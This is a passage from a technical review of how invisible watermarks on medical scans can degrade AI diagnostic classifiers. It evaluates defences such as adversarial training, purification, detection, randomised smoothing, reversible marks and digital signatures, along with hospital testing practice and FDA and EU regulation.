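| Adversarial training, 75% adversarial images | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.536 |

The strongest defence regained only 21% to 34% of the lost performance. The severity of some of these attacks may partly explain the difference from Sadik and colleagues' results. The FGSM images, for example, had an average SSIM of only 52%.

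Some of the training labels may also have been wrong for the adversarial images. Pal and colleagues gave each adversarial image the label of the original X-ray, but when a clinician compared generated multi-disease images with the originals, the reading changed in about 26% of cases.

### Training on randomly drawn watermarks

Apostolidis and Papakostas argue that their attack is hard to defend against because the watermarks are local, so adversarial training would need a huge number of images. Their experiment used 81 positions, four strengths and ten payloads, which gives 3,240 combinations. Applying every combination to roughly 3,500 training X-rays would produce over 11 million images.

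The number of possible marks is a weak objection to training on marked X-rays, because the network does not need to see all of them. Each time the software uses an X-ray, it can add a mark with a random position, strength, payload and message, then discard the marked copy. Over 20 passes through the collection, the network would receive about 70,000 marked X-rays, or roughly 860 for each position. Neighbouring positions overlap, and a convolutional network uses the same filters everywhere, so some of what it learns about ripples in one place should carry over to others.

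A more serious problem is that random sampling trains the network on average marks, while an attacker will choose the most harmful one. The software could draw ten marks for each X-ray and train on the one that gives the highest loss. This would take ten extra classifications per image and give a 65% chance that at least one of the ten is among the most harmful 10% of marks. The network would still be vulnerable to computed marks, whose designer also controls how much each moment changes. To defend against those, the search for the highest loss would have to optimise the moments too.

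The software must also mark scans of every diagnosis equally often. Otherwise the network could learn to use the watermark as a clue to the disease, the danger Eichelberg and colleagues described. Apostolidis and Papakostas left testing adversarial training to future work, so it is still unknown whether random sampling would restore accuracy on scans with their watermarks.

### Cleaning the scan before classification

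Blurring a scan weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones. A Gaussian blur with a width (standard deviation) of s pixels multiplies a stripe pattern that repeats every P pixels by

exp(−2π²s² / P²)

A blur with s = 1 would leave less than 1% of the finest possible stripes (P = 2), but 82% of a ripple with ten pixels between peaks, similar to the finest ripples in the largest Krawtchouk marks. Halving that ripple takes a blur of about 1.9 pixels. Resizing and JPEG compression also weaken fine patterns more than coarse ones.

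A blur that strong would halve the finest ripples, but it would also damage small lesions. If a 40 cm-wide chest X-ray is shrunk to 224 pixels wide, a 6 mm lung nodule is about 3.4 pixels across. If the nodule is a soft spot whose centre is 20 grey levels brighter than its surroundings, the blur would remove nearly two-thirds of that contrast.

Cleaning can also hurt a classifier trained on sharp images. In the X-ray experiments by Maliamanis and colleagues, removing fine detail did more harm than watermarking at a similar SSIM. A hospital that cleans every scan should therefore retrain the classifier on cleaned scans and measure how many small lesions it misses.

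In Pal and colleagues' tests, blur and JPEG compression raised the area under the curve by at most 0.037. They do not report testing either step against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could calculate the gradient through the blur and put the perturbation into coarse patterns that survive it, so the protection may be even smaller than these gains suggest.

#### Deep image prior

Liang, Li and Sun (2025) take a more elaborate approach in *A Baseline Method for Removing Invisible Image Watermarks using Deep Image Prior*. They train a convolutional network from scratch to reproduce one watermarked image from a fixed random input. The network learns coarse content sooner than fine detail, so an output from partway through training may contain most of the picture but little of the watermark.

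They tested the method, along with JPEG compression and diffusion purification, on everyday photographs. For each photograph, they looked for the version closest to the marked image in which a watermark reader no longer detected the mark. A mark counted as detected if more than 75% of the message bits matched. The table gives the average PSNR of these versions against the unmarked originals.

| Watermark | Marked photograph | After deep image prior | After JPEG | After diffusion purification |
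|---|---|---|---|---|
| DwtDctSVD | 38.3 dB | 35.9 dB | 31.9 dB | 29.9 dB |
| rivaGAN | 40.6 dB | 34.0 dB | 28.2 dB | 29.7 dB |
| TrustMark | 40.5 dB | 15.9 dB | 25.2 dB | 29.1 dB |
| StegaStamp | 28.3 dB | 14.0 dB | Too few successes | 23.8 dB |

In every case, the cleaned photograph differed more from the original than the marked one did. For rivaGAN, even the best method left more than four times the mean squared error of the watermark. Someone who wants to erase proof of ownership may accept that, but a radiology department would be replacing a small known disturbance with a larger one. The experiment also measured whether a reader could still detect the mark, which does not show whether a classifier would recover the right answer.

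Deep image prior was least effective at removing TrustMark and StegaStamp watermarks. Liang and colleagues recommend that marks meant to resist removal change low frequencies by a reasonable amount. Strong Krawtchouk marks come closer to doing this than low-bit marks, so they would probably be harder to remove.

A hospital would also have trouble deciding when to stop. Liang and colleagues could check up to about 1,000 intermediate images with the watermark's reader, but a hospital has no reader for an unknown mark. Stopping earlier keeps out more of the mark, but also more of the scan's fine detail.

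#### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes the best-known defence of this kind, DiffPure. DiffPure adds some random noise to the image to mask any faint perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. Ideally, this leaves a natural image without the perturbation.

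To hide a Krawtchouk mark's effect on individual moments, random noise must move them by at least a comparable amount. Dither modulation typically moves each moment by Δ/√12, which is 14 grey levels at Δ = 50 and 87 at Δ = 300. Because the patterns are orthonormal, noise of a given size per pixel moves each moment by about the same amount, so these figures are also roughly the minimum noise needed per pixel.

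On the same scale, the nodule in the earlier example has a total size of about 51, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel brightnesses. Noise of 14 grey levels would leave it detectable, but noise of 87 would hide it. With the nodule hidden, the diffusion model might fill the spot with healthy lung. Purification is therefore more promising against faint marks than against the strong ones that cause most of the harm.

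Research on photographs has found the same conflict. In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue that adding equal noise everywhere damages normal pixels and causes wrong answers, but that low noise is not enough to stop attacks. They vary the noise across the image, guided by methods for interpreting the network. In a scan, those methods may point to the lesion, so the choice of where to add more noise would need medical testing. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) adds that a purifier should not change the classifier's answers on unfamiliar kinds of clean images.

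The best results remain modest. *NADD* (2026), which uses much more noise than earlier methods, reports 44.23% accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs and calls this a record for both purification and adversarial training.

Attackers have also adapted to purification. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* lists a white-box attack from 2023 whose targets include networks protected by DiffPure. After each PGD step, the attack uses a diffusion model to pull the perturbed image back towards natural images, so the perturbation resembles something the purifier would keep.

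### Detecting altered scans

A hospital could try to detect altered scans and send them to a person instead of repairing them. Steganalysis, the statistical detection of hidden data, works because neighbouring pixels in an ordinary image are related in predictable ways that a hidden message slightly disturbs. Modern detectors are neural networks that preserve the finest detail, which an ordinary classifier tends to discard in its early layers.

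Bonnet and colleagues trained a steganalysis network called SRNet to detect adversarial photographs, using 15,651 pairs of original and FGSM images. They set it to raise a false alarm on 5% of clean images. It caught 93.5% of FGSM images and 93% to 95% of images from three attacks not in its training set. A PGD attack had only a 5.9% chance of misleading both the classifier and the detector.

The researchers then tried to strengthen the attack by using a method from steganography, the craft of hiding messages undetectably, to choose which pixels to change and by how much. The perturbation became nearly three times as large, but SRNet's detection rate fell to 20.7% and the chance of misleading both systems rose to 69.9%. The researchers concluded that steganography helps the attacker more than the defender, but they did not retrain SRNet on the new images, which might have restored some of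 its advantage.

Other detectors use the classifier's internal response to an image. Ma and colleagues trained a simple model to separate clean images from attacked ones using the values that a ResNet-50 computes just before its final scores. On retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images, this detector's area under the ROC curve was above 98% for all four attacks they tried. Similar detectors often score below 80% against some attacks on everyday photographs.

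Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's simple response to medical images. A clean scan activates a small part of the network's internal map, so a disturbance elsewhere stands out. Their heat maps showed that attacks moved the network's attention from the lesion to unrelated areas.

They also report that detectors trained on FGSM or PGD recognised the other attacks with an area under the curve of 100%. This result is weaker than it appears because they trained and tested the detectors on versions of the same scans, so the clean test images were also in the training data.

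Attackers can also evade this kind of detector. Apostolidis and Papakostas describe a method by Yao and colleagues (2021) that can be combined with any attack to hide its effect on the network's internal features. Ma and colleagues had already suggested that an attack concentrated on diseased areas might evade detection by producing features that look normal.

A watermark poses a different problem for steganalysis, because finding one is little evidence of an attack. A hospital may have hidden a patient's details or an authentication code in the scan, and a detector of hidden data will flag that mark too. If the hospital marks every image, the detector will flag them all. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Medical Image Blind Integrity Verification with Krawtchouk Moments*, used the same moments as the 2022 attack to sort medical images into original and modified ones. Such a system can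 detect that someone changed a scan, but an authorised watermark is also a change.

Feature-based detection seems better suited to the task, because a watermark that barely affects the classifier should barely change its features. But Ma and colleagues tested strong attacks with full access to the network, and a watermark that only just pushes a borderline scan over the decision boundary may leave the classifier's features looking normal.

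When attacks are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. If one scan in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector with SRNet's settings will flag about 50 clean scans for each adversarial scan it catches. Staff who have to check that many clean scans may stop taking the alarms seriously.

### Randomised smoothing

The defences above can fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee for every change up to a certain size, whether it is a watermark, PGD noise or something else. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) presents the version that medical researchers have since adopted.

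The software makes many copies of a scan, adds different Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each one, and classifies them all. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common class. If that class has a probability p_A above one half, no change with a total size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the answer. Here the size of a change is the square root of its summed squared pixel changes, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if σ = 0.25 and the probability is 99%, Φ⁻¹ is 2.33 and the radius R is 0.58.

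The guarantee works because the noisy copies of two similar scans overlap heavily, so the share of votes for each class can't change much from one scan to the other. If one class has a large lead, a small change to the scan can't overturn it.

Software can only estimate p_A from a sample. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) explains that the software therefore uses a lower bound on p_A that holds with a chosen level of confidence, and that more samples allow a larger radius. With 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, the bound can't exceed about 99.993% even if every copy gets the same answer, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

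The earlier estimate LΔ²/12 gives the total squared change of a Krawtchouk mark. After scaling, the faintest 2022 mark has a size of about 0.57 and the strongest about 10.7. Both figures would double if the marks had four times the expected squared change, as the 2016 measurements suggest they might. The table shows what a certificate would require.

| Noise σ | Noise in grey levels | Share of noisy copies that must agree to cover 0.57 | Largest possible radius with 100,000 copies |
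|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 98.9% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 87% | 1.9 |
| 1.0 | 255 | 72% | 3.8 |
| 2.8 | 714 | 58% | 10.7 |

Covering the faintest mark requires either noise of a quarter of the full brightness range and near-unanimous votes, or stronger noise and a smaller majority. The strongest mark requires noise nearly three times the full range, which would leave little of the scan for a classifier to use.

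Fainter ordinary marks are easier to cover, but they did almost no harm in the first place. In a 224-pixel image, a PSNR of 61 dB, typical of the low-bit marks that Zedan and colleagues tested, corresponds to a size of 0.20, and 67 dB corresponds to 0.10. With σ = 0.25, covering marks of these sizes requires about 79% and 66% of the copies to agree, respectively.

*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applies the same method and formula to networks that outline structures in medical images. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies the method to a medical vision-language model, adding noise to the image and taking the most likely answer to the question. The limits in the table apply to both, so neither could certify an answer against the strongest 2022 marks without extreme noise or vastly more copies.

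Small lesions set a stricter limit that improving the method can't remove. The nodule from the earlier example has a size of only 0.20 on this scale. If a classifier correctly diagnoses a scan with the nodule and an otherwise identical scan without it, its answer must change somewhere between them, so the two certified radii can't add up to more than 0.20. A radius of 0.57 around both scans would mean that the classifier gives the same answer with or without the nodule.

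Larger signs of disease allow a larger radius. A patch of pneumonia 60 pixels across and 20 grey levels brighter than healthy lung has a size of about 4.2, so the scans with and without it could each in principle have a radius of 2.1. That would cover the faintest Krawtchouk mark, but not the strongest.

A smoothed classifier can also be consistently wrong, so a certificate does not show that the diagnosis is right. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies to a given radius. Raising σ allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy on clean images. Because the guarantee covers the worst possible change of a given size, a smoothed classifier may resist many ordinary watermarks outside its certified radius, though this would have to be tested.

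### The attention network

Zedan and colleagues present their attention network, AGFR-Net, as robust to watermarks. It adds three components to a standard design, which reweight the network's internal features, filter the detail passed from early layers to later ones, and sharpen the outline. They say the design increases sensitivity to subtle pixel changes. This somewhat contradicts the claim of robustness, because a network that resists watermarks should respond less to such changes.

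AGFR-Net was the best of the six networks at outlining tumours and nodules, with or without a watermark. Whether watermarking harmed it less than the others depends on the measure. With the standard wavelet watermark, its IoU fell the most of the six on brain scans and, by a tiny margin, the least on lung scans. Its Dice score fell the least in five of the six comparisons at standard strengths. With the wavelet watermark on brain scans, its Dice score fell by 0.10%, compared with 0.29% to 0.59% for the others.

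These differences are too small to establish an advantage. AGFR-Net's Dice score on brain scans fell by 0.0009 with the wavelet mark, but the score's standard deviation between training runs was about 0.002. The reported mean IoU also fell by 0.0039, which is more than the change in Dice suggests. For a single tumour outline, a fall of 0.0009 in Dice would lower IoU by about 0.0014.

The researchers also removed the three additions in turn to measure what each contributed. The complete network scored the same in this experiment as on unmarked scans, so the experiment appears to show that the additions improve segmentation in general, but it does not show that they protect against watermarks.

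The ordinary networks lost about as little accuracy as AGFR-Net, and Zedan and colleagues did not test any of the six networks with searched or computed watermarks. Their results support using AGFR-Net for more accurate outlines, but not as a defence.

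## Hospital practice and watermarks that leave the diagnosis intact

Besides defending the classifier, a hospital can choose which software watermarks its scans, when to watermark them, and whether the classifier receives a watermarked copy. These choices depend on the route a scan takes through the hospital.

### From the scanner to the classifier

Hospitals exchange scans in DICOM, an international standard first published in 1993. Each file contains the pixels and a header with details such as the patient's name and the scanner's settings. The scanner sends the file to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS). According to *DICOMHawk* (2026), the PACS stores the files, gives other machines access to them over the network, and connects to the hospital's information system. Workstations and diagnostic software retrieve copies, and the software usually resizes its copy before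 passing it to the classifier.

The table lists the points on this route where someone could add a watermark.

| Point | Who could change the pixels | What they have access to |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | The manufacturer, through its software | Original pixels, but usually not the hospital's classifier |
| Gateway before the archive | A security supplier or the hospital's IT staff | Every scan on its way to the archive |
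| Hospital network | An intruder on an unencrypted connection | Scans in transit |
| Archive | An administrator, the archive's supplier or an intruder with write access | Stored scans, and often the classifier's results |
| Export to another clinic | The operator of the software that prepares the files | The copy that leaves the hospital |
| Diagnostic software | Its supplier | The resized pixels and the model's parameters |

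The gateway is a small computer between the scanner and the archive. Eichelberg and colleagues describe a proposal to use one to sign images, because most scanners can't sign them. A watermarking product could run there too. They also mention that most ultrasound machines write the patient's name into the picture, so some pixels change before any security software runs.

Searching for a harmful watermark also requires the classifier's outputs. An archive administrator may have them, because diagnostic software often sends its results back to the archive. An intruder who can only intercept scans would have to develop the watermark on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the real classifier. The software's supplier has the model's parameters and could use them to compute a watermark directly.

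### Accident, misuse and tampering

A hospital can cause harm by accident if it buys a product that watermarks every scan for protection and the marks lead the classifier to make more mistakes. Because nobody has chosen the mark's position to do damage, the average loss of accuracy over all positions is the best guide to the risk. Studies of faint ordinary marks found very small losses, but these can still add up in a large hospital. A net loss of 0.15 percentage points, the largest that Mohammed and colleagues measured, would mean 75 more wrong answers in 50,000 scans. Staff might never notice, because these errors would look like the classifier's usual ones.

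An insider or supplier could instead misuse the watermarking software by choosing settings that harm the classifier. The closest example is the 2022 search over 81 positions, in which the embedding software worked normally throughout. Bortsova and colleagues note that other researchers have described strong financial incentives for attacking medical image analysis. Someone seeking money would probably want a particular error, such as more diagnoses of a disease that is expensive to treat. The 2022 experiment measured only accuracy, so it does not show that changing a watermark's position can produce such targeted errors.

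Tampering in transit requires access to the network or to a poorly protected server. For *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet in January 2026 for machines that answer DICOM requests. Filtering out decoys and other false signals reduced the apparent number by 39% and left 3,979 services that used no encryption and accepted connections without authentication. Of these, 1,551 had known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit remotely. About half of the services showed no sign of maintenance over the next five months.

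An outsider can use DICOM's ordinary storage command to add a falsified scan to a server without access controls. Yaben and colleagues counted the services an outsider could reach. To avoid touching patient data, they sent only a connection request and a test message, so their count doesn't show how many services would have stored a forged scan or whether anyone has sent one. They also ran a decoy server for 324 days. Most visitors who tested the connection never tried to take data, perhaps because they had recognised the decoy.

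### What a watermark offers an attacker

Someone who can already edit a scan does not need a watermark to mislead the classifier. PGD noise fitted to the classifier should mislead it much more often than a watermark that changes the scan by the same total amount.

A watermark gives the attacker a plausible reason for the change. Staff who compare a scan with the original and find faint ripples may not be suspicious if their hospital watermarks its images. A detector of hidden data is little help there because it flags every scan. An encrypted message also looks random, so an insider could try a thousand encryption keys, keep the one whose pattern harms the classifier most, and leave nothing suspicious in the message.

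An approved watermarking product also saves the attacker work, because once they have chosen a harmful setting, the software applies it to every later scan without another intrusion. If the hospital signs its images after marking them, the altered pixels will have a valid signature.

A hospital that keeps its original scans can check whether a marked scan was changed in any way besides the watermark. It can run the watermarking software again on the original with the recorded key, message and settings, then compare the result with the marked scan pixel by pixel. If the software always produces the same output from the same inputs, added PGD noise will appear as a difference. But the check will not expose an insider who chose harmful settings, because the software will reproduce the harmful mark exactly. To detect a harmful mark, the hospital has to measure its effect on the classifier.

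### How widely hospitals use watermarks

This excuse works only in hospitals that watermark their scans. Apostolidis and Papakostas base their warning on the "massive use" of watermarks for security, and write that watermarking is widely used in medical image analysis. They cite no source for either claim. Zedan and colleagues also say at the start of their 2026 paper that watermarking is widely used to protect medical images, but they give no figure.

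Eichelberg and colleagues gave a different account in their 2020 review of PACS security. They found relatively many publications on medical watermarking but no standard, so every method was proprietary. They wrote that security measures specific to medical imaging, including watermarks, may be in use for sending scans between institutions but are not common in routine work inside hospitals. Two of the three authors worked for a health IT company, so they probably knew the market, but this was their judgement and not a count of hospitals.

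More recent work gives little sign that this has changed. Mahajan and Powell (2025), in *Improving authenticity and provenance in digital biomarkers*, argue for watermarking health data such as recordings from wearable sensors. The current uses they mention are in PDF files and video streaming. For health care, they write about future opportunities and the need for standards that would let different record systems work together.

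*A fast and semi-fragile high-capacity digital watermarking system for MRI images* (George, George and Manuel, 2026) presents a system for telemedicine, but the researchers tested it on public scans, some of which they had converted from DICOM to JPG. Each pixel of the marked image takes 64 bits, eight times as many as in an 8-bit scan. The message is sensitive to rounding by design, so converting the image back to an ordinary format would probably destroy the message. A hospital therefore could not simply add this system to an existing archive.

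None of these sources reports how many hospitals watermark scans, so the number is unknown. The evidence suggests limited use, and no data support the claim of "massive use".

The studies of watermarks and classifiers are experiments on collections of images, and none reports a patient who was misdiagnosed because of a watermark. Such a case could still have gone unnoticed, because to discover it a hospital would need an unmarked copy of the scan and a reason to run the classifier on both.

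### Reversible watermarks

The simplest protection is to classify the scan first and watermark it afterwards. This works for copies that leave the hospital, but the receiving clinic may run its own diagnostic software on the watermarked copy. If the watermark is reversible, the clinic can remove it before analysis.

Difference expansion, a standard reversible method, hides one bit in a pair of neighbouring pixels. Let their grey levels be x and y, with x at least as large as y. The software calculates

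l = ⌊(x + y) / 2⌋ and h = x − y

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It replaces the difference h with h′ = 2h + b, where b is the message bit, and converts back to pixels with

x′ = l + ⌊(h′ + 1) / 2⌋ and y′ = l − ⌊h′ / 2⌋

Suppose the pixels are 100 and 98, and the bit is 1. The average l is 99 and the difference h is 2. The new difference is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the marked pixels are 99 + 3 = 102 and 99 − 2 = 97.

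The receiver starts with 102 and 97. Their average is 99.5, which rounds down to 99, and their difference is 5. The difference is odd, so the bit was 1. Halving 5 and rounding down gives the original difference, 2. With an average of 99 and a difference of 2, the formulas give the original values, 100 and 98.

The receiver can recover the original image exactly only if the watermarked pixels arrive unchanged. If compression changes the 97 to 98, the receiver calculates an average of 100 and a difference of 4. It then reads the bit as 0 and restores the pixels as 101 and 99. The pixel error is small, but the message is now wrong. If the message includes a code for checking the restored image, the receiver will at least detect that recovery failed.

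Removal also has to come before the diagnostic software resizes the scan. If a hospital installed the removal software only on radiologists' workstations, a classifier that retrieves its copies directly from the archive would still receive marked scans.

Such a mistake could matter more than with low-bit marks, because these reversible marks change the pixels more. If every pair in a scan had a difference of 2 and carried a random bit, the PSNR would be 45.7 dB. Low-bit replacement in every pixel hides twice as many bits at 51.1 dB. The change is larger at sharp edges. With a bit of 0, pixels of 140 and 100 would become 160 and 80, so practical software avoids such pairs and records which pairs it used. It must also skip pairs in which a pixel value would go below 0 or above 255.

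The system by George and colleagues provides another way to recover the original scan. To read the message, the receiver needs an encrypted package containing the original scan's transform coefficients. Reversing the transform on those coefficients should give back the unmarked scan, which the clinic could then classify. However, the sender has to transmit the scan's content twice.

### Marks outside the region of interest

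Another option is to leave the diagnostic area untouched and mark only the background. In *Robust and fragile watermarking for medical imaging*, Meng and Yuan (2025) use brightness to separate the two. They put a fragile low-bit mark and a robust wavelet mark in the background, and test the method on a lung cancer collection.

A rule that identifies the background by brightness needs checking for each kind of scan. On CT, healthy lung is nearly as dark as the air around the patient, so a poorly chosen threshold could treat lung tissue as background. A watermark in the background can reveal tampering in the diagnostic area only if its message includes a code calculated from that area.

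Leaving the pixels that show the disease intact does not protect the classifier if the network also uses the background. Networks trained on COVID scans have learned to rely on printed letters and coloured marks, and attacks confined to the background have misled medical vision-language models.

The background of a scan is likely to have some influence on many classifiers because of their design. DenseNet and MobileNetV2 reduce a 224-pixel scan to a 7 by 7 grid of positions, each with its own features, and average the features over the grid before computing the scores. The outermost ring contains 24 of the 49 positions, so nearly half of the average comes from the edges of the scan. Training may make the features there weak on ordinary scans, but a watermark is a new pattern and could produce stronger ones.

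A hospital could set the background to black before classification, which would remove the mark. This also changes the input, so the classifier would need training or testing on scans prepared the same way.

### Zero-watermarks

A zero-watermark leaves every pixel unchanged. The software extracts features from the scan, combines them with information such as a logo, and encrypts the result to produce a key, according to Health Imaging's *‘Zero’ watermarking images provides needed security, but can’t fully safeguard radiology data*.

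In a simple version, the software compares the average brightness of neighbouring blocks and writes 1 if the first is brighter and 0 otherwise. Suppose four comparisons give 1011 and four bits of the logo are 0110. The software writes 1 wherever the two differ and 0 elsewhere, and stores the result, 1101, outside the image. To check the scan later, it repeats the brightness comparisons and compares the new bits with the stored code in the same way. If the brightness comparisons still give 1011, this recovers the logo's bits, 0110.

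The hospital has to keep the stored code safe and linked to the right scan. If the code is lost, the scan itself contains no evidence of its origin.

A robust zero-watermark may also miss the changes that most affect a classifier. Suppose a watermark bit records which of two neighbouring blocks is brighter, and their average brightnesses are 120 and 90. Changing every pixel by one grey level can't reverse that comparison, so the bit stays the same. Yet an adversarial change of this size reduced the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' chest X-ray network to 0%. Schemes such as *A SURF and SVD-based robust zero-watermarking for medical image integrity* are therefore better suited to showing where an image came from than to ruling out adversarial perturbations.

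### Digital signatures

A digital signature also leaves the pixels unchanged, and it detects changes as small as one grey level. The signing software calculates a fingerprint, a short code that almost certainly changes if any signed value does. It signs the fingerprint with a private key and stores the signature in the DICOM header, along with a certificate that identifies the signer. The receiver recalculates the fingerprint and checks it against the signature with the signer's public key. DICOM has supported signatures on whole images or parts of them since 2001.

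Lossy compression invalidates a digital signature on an image's pixels just as tampering does, so the hospital has to compress first and sign afterwards, or sign each new version. To stop attackers from deleting signatures, the hospital can reject unsigned scans, but only if all its scanners and outside suppliers sign their images. Eichelberg and colleagues reported in 2020 that very few scanners could sign images. They also found no well-accepted standard suitable for a PACS for automatically renewing the certificates these devices need.

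Signatures expire too, usually within a few years, because computers get faster and researchers find weaknesses in older algorithms. Re-signing a large archive before each expiry is impractical. Eichelberg and colleagues describe two alternatives. A trusted outside service can add the date to the fingerprint and sign both, although its signature will also eventually expire. The hospital can instead publish the fingerprint in a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter.

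A valid signature shows who signed the scan and that nobody has changed it since, but the scan could have been altered before it was signed. A hospital should therefore sign scans as early as possible, ideally at the scanner or a gateway next to it, and have the diagnostic software check the signature before classifying the scan.

### An acceptance test for watermarking products

Some hospitals may still need a watermark that stays in the pixels. Before buying a product, they can test it with their own classifier on four versions of the same scans.

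| Version | Preparation | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The scan as the classifier normally receives it | Baseline |
| Re-saved | Every step of the watermarking process except adding the message | Comparison with clean scans shows the effect of conversion, resizing and compression |
| Marked | The complete process | Comparison with re-saved scans shows the effect of the mark |
| Noisy | Re-saved, with random noise of the same total squared change in the same area | Comparison with marked scans shows whether the mark's pattern does more harm than noise |

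Neither the 2022 study nor Zedan and colleagues included the re-saved or noisy version. The noise should match the mark at the size the classifier uses, because shrinking the image could otherwise weaken one more than the other and make the comparison unfair.

If the product can place marks in different positions, the hospital should report both the average loss and the worst loss, which shows what an insider might achieve. The hospital can use half of the patients to find the most harmful position and the other half to measure the loss at that position.

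Because accuracy shows only the net change, the hospital should count changed diagnoses in both directions. Suppose it compares marked and re-saved versions of scans from 2,000 patients, one scan each. With the mark, 14 correct answers become wrong and 8 wrong answers become correct. Accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points, but 22 patients get a different answer. If the mark were as likely to correct an error as to cause one, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. The test would show that the mark changes diagnoses, but not that it makes them worse on average. The hospital should also count missed diseases and false alarms separately, because they harm patients in different ways.

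The fewer scans a hospital tests, the less a good result proves. If none of 2,000 independent diagnoses changes, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate of change is below about 0.15%. With 240 scans, roughly the size of the CT test set in 2022, the limit is 1.25%. Several images from the same patient provide less evidence than the same number from different patients.

A passing result applies only to the versions tested, so the hospital should repeat the test when either supplier updates its software or someone changes the mark's strength, payload or position.

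### Rules on manipulated inputs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates the safety and effectiveness of medical devices. Its most relevant text is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft with non-binding recommendations on what manufacturers should submit. In October 2026, Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the draft was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months.

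Several recommendations in the FDA's draft apply to ordinary watermarks, which aren't designed to deceive a classifier. The FDA wants manufacturers to describe any quality checks on input data and any processing before the model receives it. It warns that a model can learn features of the study data unrelated to the disease, and a model could come to depend on a watermark the same way. The FDA also wants manufacturers to list differences between the version they tested and the one they release, and to assess how these could affect safety and effectiveness.

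Searched and computed watermarks fit better under the draft guidance's cybersecurity section. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* reports that this section includes "model evasion" among the risks that manufacturers of connected devices should address. The National Law Review explains the term as crafting inputs to deceive a model.

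The FDA's final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), covers security in device design, labelling and applications more generally. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* points to a technical report, AAMI CR515:2025, for more detailed advice on AI. The report lists 15 types of threat to machine-learning devices, including inputs crafted to cause misclassification.

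Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which could include an ordinary watermark that the classifier's developers did not expect. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail, a description that fits searched and computed watermarks.

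AI medical devices count as high-risk under the Act if EU law requires an outside body to assess them. The duties in Article 15 will not apply to these devices until 2 August 2028, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the date for AI in regulated products.

The FDA draft and Article 15 mainly concern the company that makes the diagnostic software. That company may not know that a hospital has added a watermarking product from another supplier, so the hospital may be the only one that can test the two products together.
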